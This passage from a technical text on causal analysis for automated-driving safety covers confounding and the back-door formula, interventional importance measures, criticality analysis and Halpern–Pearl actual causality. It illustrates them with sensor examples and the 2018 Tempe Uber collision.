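| 1 | 2 | 88 | 2 | 88 |
| 2 | 3 | 94 | 2 | 94 |
| 3 | 4 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 106 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 112 |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 118 |
| 7 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 124 |

If the relief valve lifts at 120 degrees, it lifts during the seventh minute. The same alarm at minute 4 would have been harmless, because the water would already have reached its full rate. We can also calculate the effect of a safety measure: if the programmers change the water rule so that the flow keeps increasing during an alarm, the temperature never exceeds 100 degrees.

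So an ordinary structural causal model can represent an accident with feedback and no broken component, and can show which change would have prevented it. Even a fault tree could record the result, as an AND gate over "catalyst in the reactor" and "alarm before the cooling reaches its full rate". Base events do not have to be failures; the tree by Gansch and colleagues, for example, includes triggering conditions. To that extent, Leveson's objection is to how people use these models, not to what the models can represent.

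Copying each variable at every time step makes the model large. Two variables over seven minutes already require sixteen copies, and a car that updates its list of objects twenty times a second would need hundreds for a single encounter. If the time steps are longer than the fastest feedback, the model again contains a cycle within a step. The added size causes the most trouble for fault trees, because the number of possible cut sets grows very quickly with the number of events, whereas a simulation can run the equations forwards.

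Slow change is a more serious difficulty. The unrolled reactor uses the same two equations every minute, but Leveson stresses that people and organisations adapt. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, years of cost cutting before the 1984 disaster had removed the refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced the workforce. A modeller can add variables for staffing and maintenance, with arrows from budgets and production targets. But the modeller would also have to know how managers respond to such pressures, and there are few data to estimate this.

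The designers at Moerdijk initially had good reason to believe that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, because scientists had tested it. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the test. A causal graph of the plant based on this belief would have had no arrow from ethylbenzene to gas, which was correct for the original catalyst but wrong for the later one. Unrolling the graph over time would have repeated the omission at every time step of the restart.

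## The effect of a safety measure and the correlation that can hide it

Before fitting a safety measure, engineers want to know how much it will reduce the frequency of the hazard, but they often have data only from cars without it. Those data are enough if a fault tree with independent base events describes the system correctly. But in real traffic, rain, darkness and crowded streets tend to occur together, so the situations in which a sensor does well differ in several ways from those in which it does badly. Because of these other differences, a measure that looks helpful in the logs can make the system worse.

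### Confounders and the back-door formula

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate whether or not one affects the other. For example, sunny weather makes pedestrians brighter and keeps raindrops off the camera lens. If the camera misses fewer pedestrians when they are brightly lit, some or all of the difference may be due to the dry lens.

In a causal graph, a confounder creates a back-door path between the supposed cause X and the outcome Y, which is a path that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Here the path is light ← weather → misses. To remove its influence, an analyst looks for a set S of measured variables that meets two conditions, known together as the back-door criterion:

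1. No variable in S is a direct or indirect effect of X.
2. S blocks every path from X to Y that begins with an arrow into X.

A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain (i → m → j) or a fork (i ← m → j) whose middle variable m is in S. S also blocks a path that contains a collider, a variable where two arrows meet (i → m ← j), if neither m nor any of its effects is in S.

With such a set, the analyst can calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

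P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y=y | X=x, S=s) × P(S=s)

The sum runs over all values s of the variables in S. The observed probability P(Y=y | X=x) is the same sum with P(S=s | X=x) as the last factor. To adjust for weather, an engineer calculates the miss rate for bright pedestrians separately in sun, rain and snow. She then weights the three rates by how common each kind of weather is overall, rather than among bright pedestrians.

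Adjusting for every variable in the log can create a correlation that was not there before. Suppose a test car saves a recording only if the pedestrian was badly lit or the camera missed her. Every saved recording of a well-lit pedestrian then shows a miss, so good light appears to make misses more likely. The first condition rules out adjusting for whether the car saved a recording, because that is an effect of the light.

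Adjusting for a genuine confounder can also be insufficient. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) gives a graph where this happens. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies.) The graph's variables are abstract. In our example, X is the light on a pedestrian and Y is whether the camera misses her. Traffic density affects both, since headlights illuminate her and cars hide her. The time of day affects traffic density and light. A football match also affects traffic density, and it affects what people wear, which changes whether the camera misses them.

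If the engineer looks only at crowded streets, time of day and football matches become correlated, because a street that is crowded outside the rush hour is probably near a match. The light then becomes correlated with the misses through the fans' clothing. To remove this correlation, she has to adjust for either the time of day or the match as well as traffic.

### Weather, luminance and missed objects

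Gansch and colleagues work through a smaller case in which the weather affects both an object's luminance (its light intensity) and the chance that a camera-based detector misses the object. Luminance also affects detection directly. They chose the probabilities to illustrate the point and did not measure them on a real detector.

| | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all encounters | 60% | 30% | 10% |
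| Low luminance, share within this weather | 5% | 20% | 60% |
| Medium luminance, share within this weather | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| High luminance, share within this weather | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| Objects missed at low luminance | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Objects missed at medium luminance | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Objects missed at high luminance | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

Overall, the detector misses 5.5 per cent of objects. To find the rate among objects with high luminance, we first need to know what the weather is like when luminance is high. High luminance occurs in 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 40 per cent of encounters. Of these, 82.5 per cent are in sun, 15 per cent in rain and 2.5 per cent in snow. The observed and imposed rates are:

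- P(miss | high) = 0.825 × 4.0% + 0.15 × 8.0% + 0.025 × 10.5% = 4.76%
- P(miss | do(high)) = 0.6 × 4.0% + 0.3 × 8.0% + 0.1 × 10.5% = 5.85%

Both lines use the same miss rate for each kind of weather and differ only in the weights. When we observe high luminance, the sun is probably shining, but making an object brighter does not change the weather.

The same calculation for all three levels gives:

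| Luminance | Misses when observed | Misses when imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

Medium luminance is best in every kind of weather, but high luminance does better in the combined data, only because bright objects are mostly seen in sunshine. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. An engineer who relied on the observed rates would wrongly conclude that brighter is always better. Low luminance does very badly in the logs mainly because it is common in snow, and imposing it is slightly less harmful than imposing high luminance.

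### Choosing a brightness correction

Suppose the manufacturer wants to add a program that adjusts each picture's brightness before the detector processes it. Gansch and colleagues compare two versions. The first, based on the correlation, favours bright pictures and raises the miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. The second, based on the interventional figures, shifts pictures towards medium brightness and lowers the rate to 5.39 per cent.

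Both programs raise one in ten dark pictures to medium brightness, which prevents fewer than 20 misses per 100,000 objects. The published rate of 5.66 per cent fits a program that also makes half the medium pictures bright, which adds about 170 misses. The other program leaves medium pictures unchanged and darkens 40 per cent of the bright ones, which prevents almost 100 misses.

If the better program could set every picture to medium brightness, the miss rate would fall to 5.10 per cent. The program achieves only a little over a quarter of that reduction.

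The comparison assumes that a picture made brighter by software has the same miss rate as a picture of a brighter object. This is doubtful because amplifying a dark picture also amplifies its noise. The engineer will change the picture, not the light, so a real study would need miss rates for pictures brightened by software.

The formula also assumes that weather is the only confounder. If well-lit streets are also less cluttered, adjusting for weather removes only part of the bias. The engineer can't detect the remaining bias from the formula, because it uses only the variables the engineer included.

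Even with the right variables, the engineer needs enough data in every group. Only 1 per cent of encounters combine snow with high luminance, so a log of 10,000 encounters would contain about 100 of them, with 10 or 11 misses. Three more misses in that group would raise the estimated miss rate under imposed high luminance by 0.3 percentage points, which is most of the difference between that estimate and the overall rate. In their conference slides, Gansch and colleagues list the large amount of data needed to capture rare events as one of the challenges of the approach.

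### Measuring importance in a larger network

An engineer with a limited budget also has to decide which condition to tackle first. Fault tree analysts have long used importance measures for this, two of which are:

- Birnbaum importance: how much the probability of the top event changes per unit change in the probability of a base event. With independent base events, it equals P(top event | base event occurs) − P(top event | base event does not occur).
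- Risk reduction worth (RRW): the probability of the top event divided by its probability when the base event does not occur.

These measures can rank the same components differently. In the earlier tree, where the car misses about 3 pedestrians in 10,000, the radar has a Birnbaum importance of 0.01. The fusion program's is almost 1, because its failure alone is enough to cause a miss. But a perfect radar would divide the miss rate by 3, while a perfect fusion program would divide it by only 1.5.

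Gansch and colleagues apply these measures to the fault tree and the causal Bayesian network of their two-sensor perception system, again with hypothetical numbers. Sensor 1 has trouble with small and hidden objects, and sensor 2 with dense traffic and distant objects.

In the fault tree, dense traffic and distant objects both have an infinite RRW, so the top event never occurs unless both are present. A manufacturer could conclude that keeping the car out of dense traffic would eliminate missed objects. In the network, sensor 2 occasionally misses objects in light traffic too, so dense traffic has a finite RRW of 3.59. The published importance figures also imply an overall miss rate of about 1.2 in 10,000 for the tree and 1.9 in 10,000 for the network, although both use the same frequencies for the individual conditions.

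RRW conditions on an observation, so confounding can distort it in a network. Gansch and colleagues therefore define an interventional version, IRRW, and generalise it to variables with more than two states:

- RRW = P(Y) / P(Y | X = x_ref)
- IRRW = P(Y) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

Y is the event that the system misses the object, and x_ref is a reference state that represents normal conditions, such as an object that is not hidden. They also use the relative causal effect (RCE), which compares an adverse state with the reference state:

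RCE = P(Y | do(X = x)) / P(Y | do(X = x_ref))

| Adverse state | Reference state | RCE | RRW | IRRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | Light traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Largely hidden object | Object not hidden | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Small object | Normal-sized object | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

RRW and IRRW differ only for occlusion, because it is the only one of the four conditions that has causes in the network. Objects in full view tend to be large and in light traffic, which also makes them easier for the sensors to detect. The RRW of 2.49 implies that mounting the sensors so that nothing is ever hidden would eliminate 60 per cent of the misses, whereas the IRRW of 1.97 implies a reduction of 49 per cent. Occlusion is still worth tackling, but a manufacturer who put the larger figure in a safety case would overstate the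 benefit.

The RCE leaves out how often a condition occurs, so it can lead to different priorities from the IRRW. Gansch and colleagues also compare each state with all the other states of the same variable combined, which gives an RCE of 2.41 for a largely hidden object and 1.43 for a partly hidden one. But eliminating partial occlusion would reduce the misses slightly more (an IRRW of 1.26 against 1.20), because it is four and a half times as common. An engineer would use the IRRW to decide where to spend money, but would also need the RCE to show that the car copes with each known danger, since a rare condition can have a small IRRW and still be deadly when it occurs.

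### Pairs of conditions and separate paths

Cut sets are not available in a network, so an engineer can look for dangerous combinations by intervening on two conditions at once and comparing the result with a case in which both are in their reference states. The worst pair that Gansch and colleagues find is a largely hidden object in dense traffic, which makes a miss about 32 times as likely. Dense traffic with every object in full view makes a miss about 8 times as likely, and heavy occlusion multiplies this by 4. The figures multiply because each condition weakens a different sensor and the fusion step usually needs only one of the sensors.

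Gansch and colleagues conclude that pairs of conditions affecting only one sensor rank relatively low. In their figures, this is true of small objects that are largely hidden, where a miss is 9.7 times as likely, but not of distant objects in dense traffic. Distance and dense traffic both act mainly on sensor 2, yet together they make a miss 23 times as likely, the third-highest figure of all the pairs. Sensor 2 misses 6.4 per cent of objects in that combination and less than 1 per cent in every other combination.

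They also conclude that a better fusion algorithm would substantially reduce the number of missed objects. It is not obvious how, since most of these misses occur when neither sensor has reported anything. A fusion program might use earlier detections of an object, but the model represents only a single moment.

A single condition can also act along several paths. Traffic density affects the fusion result in two ways:

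- Traffic density → occlusion → sensor 1 → fusion
- Traffic density → sensor 2 → fusion

Gansch and colleagues measure the effect along one path by setting traffic to dense for that path and light for the other. The path through sensor 2 accounts for 82 per cent of the total effect and the path through occlusion for 2 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent or so appears only when traffic acts along both paths at once, because an object that sensor 1 misses is more likely to go unnoticed if sensor 2 is also performing badly.

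A manufacturer who wants the car to cope better with traffic should therefore improve sensor 2. Mounting sensor 1 higher, to give it a view over other cars, would do little to reduce the effect of traffic, even though occlusion as a whole accounts for about half the misses. Objects are also hidden in light traffic, for example behind parked vans, and the higher sensor would help there.

Path-specific effects belong to the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy, since no real street is crowded and nearly empty at the same time. An engineer can still estimate them from observations if there are no unmeasured confounders and the paths leave the starting variable by different arrows. If both paths ran through the number of vehicles in view, she could not separate the two effects this way.

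### From constructed figures to simulated ones

The examples by Gansch and colleagues prove that a correlation can mislead a designer about a safety measure, but not that it often does. The researchers suggest simulation as an intermediate step towards validation on real data.

Neurohr had already run 900 random variations of a scene in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a junction at a target speed of 25 to 60 km/h, and a cyclist who should yield crosses its path. Up to seven parked cars may block the view, and light and weather vary. The car perceives the scene through a front camera and a trained object detector. Neurohr used how hard the car had to brake as a stand-in for danger, rather than counting collisions.

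| Intervention | Change in required braking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view instead of clear view | +2.01 m/s² | 1.82 |
| Low light instead of high light | +0.85 m/s² | 1.28 |
| High precipitation instead of low | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 |

The last row makes heavy rain look harmless because, as Neurohr explains, the simulator does not implement the effect of precipitation. He concludes that "the simulation fails regarding precipitation". The causal calculation was correct for the simulated world, where rain did not affect danger, but a manufacturer could not use the row as evidence about real rain. The figures for light and parked cars need the same scrutiny, although an error there would be harder to spot because the results look plausible. Neurohr describes the implementation as preliminary.

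### Four questions about a slippery road

So far the engineer has known which conditions to examine. Koopmann and colleagues propose a procedure, called criticality analysis, for working through the many conditions that might endanger an automated car. Criticality is roughly the combined risk of everyone involved in a traffic situation. A criticality phenomenon is an influencing factor associated with increased criticality, such as heavy rain. Analysts first check that association in data and then build a causal graph to find out what lies behind it. They put four questions to the graph:

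1. How well do the phenomenon's causes in the graph explain its occurrence?
2. How large is the phenomenon's causal effect on measured criticality?
3. How much of the measured criticality does the phenomenon explain?
4. How much does a safety principle, meaning a general rule for preventing or mitigating the phenomenon, reduce measured criticality?

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. In an example with invented figures, Koopmann and colleagues treat heavy rain as the phenomenon and a long braking distance as the sign of criticality. Their results imply that heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 40 to 60 per cent, so the relative causal effect is 1.5. This answers the second question. For the third, they use the quantity

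σ = 1 − E(φ | do(no phenomenon)) / E(φ)

where φ is the measure of criticality and E its average. Braking distances are long in about 46.6 per cent of all situations and would be long in 40 per cent without heavy rain, so heavy rain explains about 14 per cent of them. This is the IRRW in another form, since σ = 1 − 1/IRRW.

The first question is meant to catch a model that has the right frequencies but the wrong causes. An expert might reproduce exactly how often heavy rain occurs but misidentify what causes it, and the model would then not help decide when the car should stay in the garage.

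Their main example is the slippery road, with a friction coefficient of at most 0.4. They measure the effect of low friction with the brake threat number, which is the braking that the driving task requires divided by the braking that the road allows. The steer threat number is the same ratio for sideways acceleration. For example, a coefficient of 0.8 allows braking of roughly 8 m/s², and a coefficient of 0.4 allows about half that. If the car has to brake at 3 m/s² before a bend, its brake threat number is about 0.4 on the better surface and 0.75 on the slippery one. If the number is above 1, the car cannot brake as hard as the task requires. The 2022 version combines both numbers, while the 2025 journal version by Koopmann and colleagues uses the brake threat number.

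The graph covers a single car on a bend or at a junction, with no other vehicle that affects what it does. From the graph alone, software found a set of nine variables that satisfies the back-door criterion:

- The type, wet grip, pressure and temperature of the tyres
- The longitudinal slip of the wheels and the slip angle
- The car's speed, planned steering and planned acceleration

A car can measure or infer all nine variables in the set, so the manufacturer knows before the first test drive what to record. The set does not include weather, although weather makes the road icy. Suppose the car slows down whenever the temperature falls below freezing. Freezing weather then reduces both friction and speed, so ice looks less dangerous in the logs than it is. Adjusting for speed blocks this path, so the engineer does not need to record the temperature.

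The two slip variables are more questionable. They satisfy the criterion only if the graph treats slip as a cause of the friction coefficient, not an effect. Grip does change with slip, but wheels also slip more on an icy road. An engineer who adjusted for slip measured after the car had reached the ice would be adjusting for an effect of the phenomenon, which the first condition forbids. Slip and friction affect each other over time, but Koopmann and colleagues leave time-dependent graphs for future research.

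### What a targeted measure allows an engineer to claim

Koopmann and colleagues propose an ice rule that keeps the car off the road in freezing, wet weather. They prefer it to the five-metre distance rule, and their preference doesn't depend on how many accidents each rule prevents.

Suppose a town has 1,000 critical situations a year. In 900 of them, a car is too close to another on a dry road, and in the other 100, a car slides on ice with nobody near it. The distance rule prevents half of the dry-road situations, and the ice rule prevents 90 per cent of the ice situations. The distance rule therefore reduces critical situations by 45 per cent and the ice rule by only 9 per cent, so the distance rule is much better on average.

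The manufacturer now wants to sell the car in the mountains, where 600 of every 1,000 critical situations involve ice. There, the distance rule prevents only 20 per cent of the total, and the ice rule 54 per cent. The earlier average of 45 per cent would be badly wrong in the mountains, but the finding that the ice rule prevents 90 per cent of slides still holds as long as ice forms and acts the same way in both places.

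The difference affects what the manufacturer can write in a safety case. Koopmann and colleagues give three objections to a rule that does not target a known mechanism:

- There is no guarantee that it works in other situations with the same cause, such as swerving on an icy road without other traffic.
- It supports a claim about the average threat number, but not about a particular class of danger.
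- The rule may make the car drive inefficiently where the danger is absent, for example by keeping an unnecessary distance from parked vehicles.

The first two objections apply more to using the distance rule as evidence about ice than to the rule itself. If the manufacturer analysed the rule as a measure against short gaps, with a graph and data for that danger, the rule would support a specific claim too. A car could reasonably have both rules. An untargeted measure can still be worth adopting when nobody understands the mechanism, provided the safety case claims no more than the average improvement under the conditions in which engineers measured it.

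Knowing the mechanism also makes the claim easier to test. If a measure works by increasing grip, it should help much more on wet roads than on dry ones. Road engineers have seen this pattern after resurfacing slippery stretches. If accidents had fallen equally in wet and dry weather, the engineers would have had reason to suspect another cause, such as new speed cameras.

A rule aimed at a specific hazard can still miss some cases of it. The ice rule applies only when heavy precipitation and frost coincide, so it would let the car drive on a wet road that has frozen on a clear night. Answering the fourth question should reveal this weakness, because an engineer who calculated the rule's effect on low friction would find that the car still drove on much of the ice.

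Koopmann and colleagues (2022) left the quantification of the friction example to future work. In *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) review the results of the German research project behind the method. They report progress in identifying phenomena and modelling their causes, but only theoretical advances in deriving and evaluating safety principles, because the project lacked the capacity to carry out that step.

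## What caused a particular accident

Criticality analysis describes many situations at once. It can show that ice makes skids more likely, but not whether ice caused a particular skid that killed a cyclist, when the driver may also have been asleep. Philosophers distinguish type causality, which concerns general claims, from actual causality, which concerns particular events. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year.

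In a safety case, the claim that a car will miss at most 3 pedestrians in 10,000 is about future encounters, so it needs type causality. Findings about a single accident are mainly evidence about the argument's assumptions, such as the assumption that a human supervisor will take over when the software fails. They can also show that a repair would have prevented a past collision, though the same repair may not prevent a future one.

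### The but-for test

Courts call an event a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This test is counterfactual, so engineers can apply it with a structural causal model, as in the earlier example of the missed pedestrian.

In the earlier fault tree, the car misses a pedestrian if the camera and the radar both miss her or if the fusion program fails. Suppose both sensors missed her and the fusion program worked. If either sensor had detected her, the car would have detected her too, so each miss is a but-for cause. The but-for test works well here because two barriers failed and either would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

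The but-for test counts a fault as a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it. The test works badly in cases of overdetermination, where either of two faults would have been enough. For example, while a car is braking for a pedestrian, its route planner and speed controller might both wrongly send the command to release the brakes at the same instant. Either command alone would have released the brakes, so neither is a but-for cause, and the release seems to have no cause.

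Pre-emption occurs if the planner's command arrives 50 milliseconds earlier and opens the brake valve, so that the valve is already open when the speed controller's command arrives. Any engineer would say that the planner released the brakes. By the but-for test, however, the planner's command was not a cause, because the speed controller would have released the brakes anyway.

If we describe the effect more exactly, as a release at a particular millisecond, the planner becomes a but-for cause, but so does a slightly weak battery that slowed the valve by a millisecond.

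### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. It applies to a structural causal model whose background factors have the values they had in the accident. In the 2015 version, a set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of a harm if three conditions hold:

- AC1: X had the values x, and the harm occurred.
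- AC2: There are other values for X, and a set W of further variables, such that the harm does not occur if we give X those other values while holding W at the values it actually had.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that it allows some other variables to be held at their actual values. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Halpern points out that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

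For the pre-emption case, let P and S be 1 if the planner and the speed controller send the release command. The model needs two more variables, which record whose command actually opened the valve:

- PV ← P
- SV ← 1 if S = 1 and PV = 0
- K ← 1 if PV = 1 or SV = 1, where K = 1 means that the brakes release

In the accident, P, S, PV and K were 1 and SV was 0. To test whether the planner's command (P) was a cause, we hold SV at 0 and set P to 0. PV then becomes 0 and the brakes stay on, so the planner's command was a cause. If we instead set the speed controller's command (S) to 0, the planner's command still opens the valve, whichever other variables we hold fixed, so the speed controller's command was not a cause.

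For the simultaneous commands, K depends directly on P and S. If we freeze S at 1, changing P doesn't keep the brakes on, so we have to change both. Under the 2015 version, the pair is therefore the cause, and each command is "part of a cause".

The 2001 and 2005 versions let the analyst set W to values it did not have, for example by supposing that the speed controller had stayed silent. To keep this from producing absurd causes, they also require that the harm still occur when X has its actual values and W has the imagined ones, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2005 version extends this requirement to cases where only some of the variables in W take their imagined values.

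| Case | But-for test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors miss her | Each miss | Each miss | Each miss |
| Both commands arrive together | Neither command | Each command | Only the pair |
| The planner's command arrives first | Neither command | The planner's | The planner's |

Every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions. Halpern thinks both answers in the second row have some merit, and he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

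### Disputed verdicts

The 2005 revision responded to an example by Hopkins and Pearl, in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires and another man shoots the prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death. Our fault tree has the same logical form. If the camera misses the pedestrian and the radar finds her, but the fusion program then drops the detection, the camera and the fusion program are both causes of the accident under the 2001 version, while only the fusion program is a cause under the later versions.

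A second dispute affects whether a safety measure gets credit for a good safety record. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival. A backup radar plays the same role on a journey during which the camera missed nobody. The 2015 version makes the radar only part of a cause, together with the camera's success, which seems a better description of such a journey for a safety case.

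Under the older versions, whether something counts as a cause sometimes depends on what else could have happened. Suppose company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant in a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. A is a cause under all versions. Under the older ones, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A's only alternative was to dump nothing. Under the 2015 version, B is not a cause in either case, although Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor.

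### From single accidents to fault trees

A minimal cut set is a way the system could fail, while an actual cause is something that contributed to one particular failure. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out how the two are related. Their example is a lock in Utrecht that should open for migrating fish when members of the public watching an underwater camera online ring a virtual doorbell. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to act.

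Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, every member of every minimal cut set that occurred is an actual cause. If the fault tree is a true tree, in which no event feeds two gates, every actual cause also belongs to one of those cut sets, so an investigator who knows which base events occurred can read the causes off the cut sets. The method cannot handle the brake commands, because an ordinary fault tree has only AND and OR gates, which cannot represent a command that fails to act because another arrived first.

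Causality checking, which Florian Leitner-Fischer and Stefan Leue developed, goes from a model of the system to a fault tree. It has roughly four steps:

1. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and events, and state the hazard.
2. A model checker, a program that explores the sequences of events the model allows, separates those that reach the hazard from those that do not.
3. An algorithm compares the two groups, using conditions adapted from the Halpern–Pearl definition. It looks for the smallest combinations of events that lead to the hazard, and checks whether their order, or the absence of some other event, also matters.
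4. The combinations that remain become the branches of a fault tree.

In one dangerous sequence at a level crossing, a train approaches, the gate sticks open, a lamp fails, a car drives onto the rails and the train arrives. The lamp failure is not part of the cause, because the sequence is just as dangerous without it. In a harmless sequence, the car leaves the rails before the train arrives, so the branch describing the cause has to record that the car was still on the rails.

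The procedure applies a definition made for single accidents to every accident in the model, and so produces a general model of accidents. It can't find a cause that the engineers left out of the system model, and the number of sequences grows very quickly with the size of the system. Checking a single suspected cause can also be hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether one event is a cause under his 2015 definition is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all large models. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) calls this narrower task "checking causality" and does it with software that solves large logical formulas.

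### Why–Because Analysis

Accident investigators rarely have equations, but they can apply the but-for test by hand using Why–Because Analysis, which the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. They start from the accident, ask why it happened, write down the factors that explain it and repeat the question for each factor. The resulting causal graph can branch, and it can include a manager's decision as easily as a broken valve, which partly addresses Leveson's complaint about chains of failure events.

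The investigators then check each arrow in the graph by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the factor. If so, they remove the arrow. They also ask whether each effect could have failed to happen even with all the listed factors present. If it could, a factor is missing.

Overdetermination causes trouble here too. Each of the two simultaneous release commands fails the first check, and removing both leaves the release unexplained. The investigators would have to combine them into one factor, "at least one program commands a release".

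### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

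| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
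| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber's engineers had added because they worried the car would react violently to false alarms. After that second, their design allowed hard braking only if it could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

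A simplified Why–Because graph of the collision, with causes below their effects, might look like this:

```
The car strikes the pedestrian
├── She crosses the car's lane
├── Uber's system does not brake in time
│   ├── It predicts her path only 1.2 s before impact
│   │   ├── It ignores her history when her class changes
│   │   └── It does not expect people to cross there
│   └── It holds back hard braking
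├── Volvo's emergency braking does not act
│   └── Uber's engineers have it switched off
└── The operator does not brake in time
    ├── She is looking at her phone
    └── Nobody else in the car is watching the road
```

Most of the main branches pass the but-for check, though the evidence varies. For the late prediction, Uber simulated the scene with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking. The new software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact, and avoided her. But Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show whether keeping the history would have been enough by itself.

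Holding back hard braking was probably not a but-for cause of the collision, though it was a but-for cause of the collision happening at 63 km/h. If we remove only the one-second pause, the system still may not brake hard when braking cannot prevent a collision, so the car does little more than sound its alert a second earlier. If we remove only that ban, the car has a fifth of a second left to brake. If we remove both, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds and the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up gives an impact at 50 to 55 km/h.

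Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because the slowing car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed Volvo had designed the function for. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, supports the result. In that test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably.

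Volvo chose the variations, so the 17 out of 20 is not a probability of 85 per cent. The simulations also assume that nothing else would have changed. Uber had switched the function off partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, so simply leaving it on might have created new faults. After the accident, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

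The operator was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

The influence of Uber's safety management is harder to test. About five months before the accident, the company had replaced two-person crews with single operators. Its supervisors rarely watched videos from the cameras facing the operators, although between April 2017 and February 2018 such videos had exposed 18 operators breaking the phone ban. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. No simulation can show whether a colleague in the next seat would have made her put the phone away. The NTSB relied on research showing that people are very poor at supervising automation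 that rarely fails, which is a claim about type causality. This research supports the judgement that the company's decisions contributed, but with less certainty than a rerun of the braking.

### Choosing the variables and the normal case

The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies causes relative to a model, so an analyst who can choose the variables may be able to choose what counts as the cause. In the example of the two simultaneous brake commands, one added variable is enough. Suppose the analyst adds a variable for "the speed controller alone released the brakes" and lets K depend on that variable and P. The new variable was 0 in the accident. If we hold it at 0 and remove the planner's command, the brakes stay on, so the planner becomes the only cause. Adding the corresponding variable for the planner instead would make the speed controller the only cause.

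Halpern defends the result in an example of the same form, in which lightning and a dropped match start a forest fire. He argues that a modeller who includes such a variable evidently cares whether the lightning was responsible. That argument would be of little help in an inquiry where the planner and the speed controller came from different suppliers. A better safeguard is to require a reason for any asymmetry in the model. A log showing which command opened the valve provides one in the pre-emption case, but no record gives a reason to treat the two programs differently when the commands arrive together.

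Adding detail can also change a verdict in a less suspicious way. Under the 2001 version, the camera counted as a cause of the accident even though the radar had found the pedestrian and the fusion program had dropped her. If the model has a separate variable for "both sensors missed her", as the fault tree does, the camera no longer counts as a cause under that version, because the variable was 0 at the time. This is why Caltais and colleagues find that two logically equivalent fault trees can have different actual causes.

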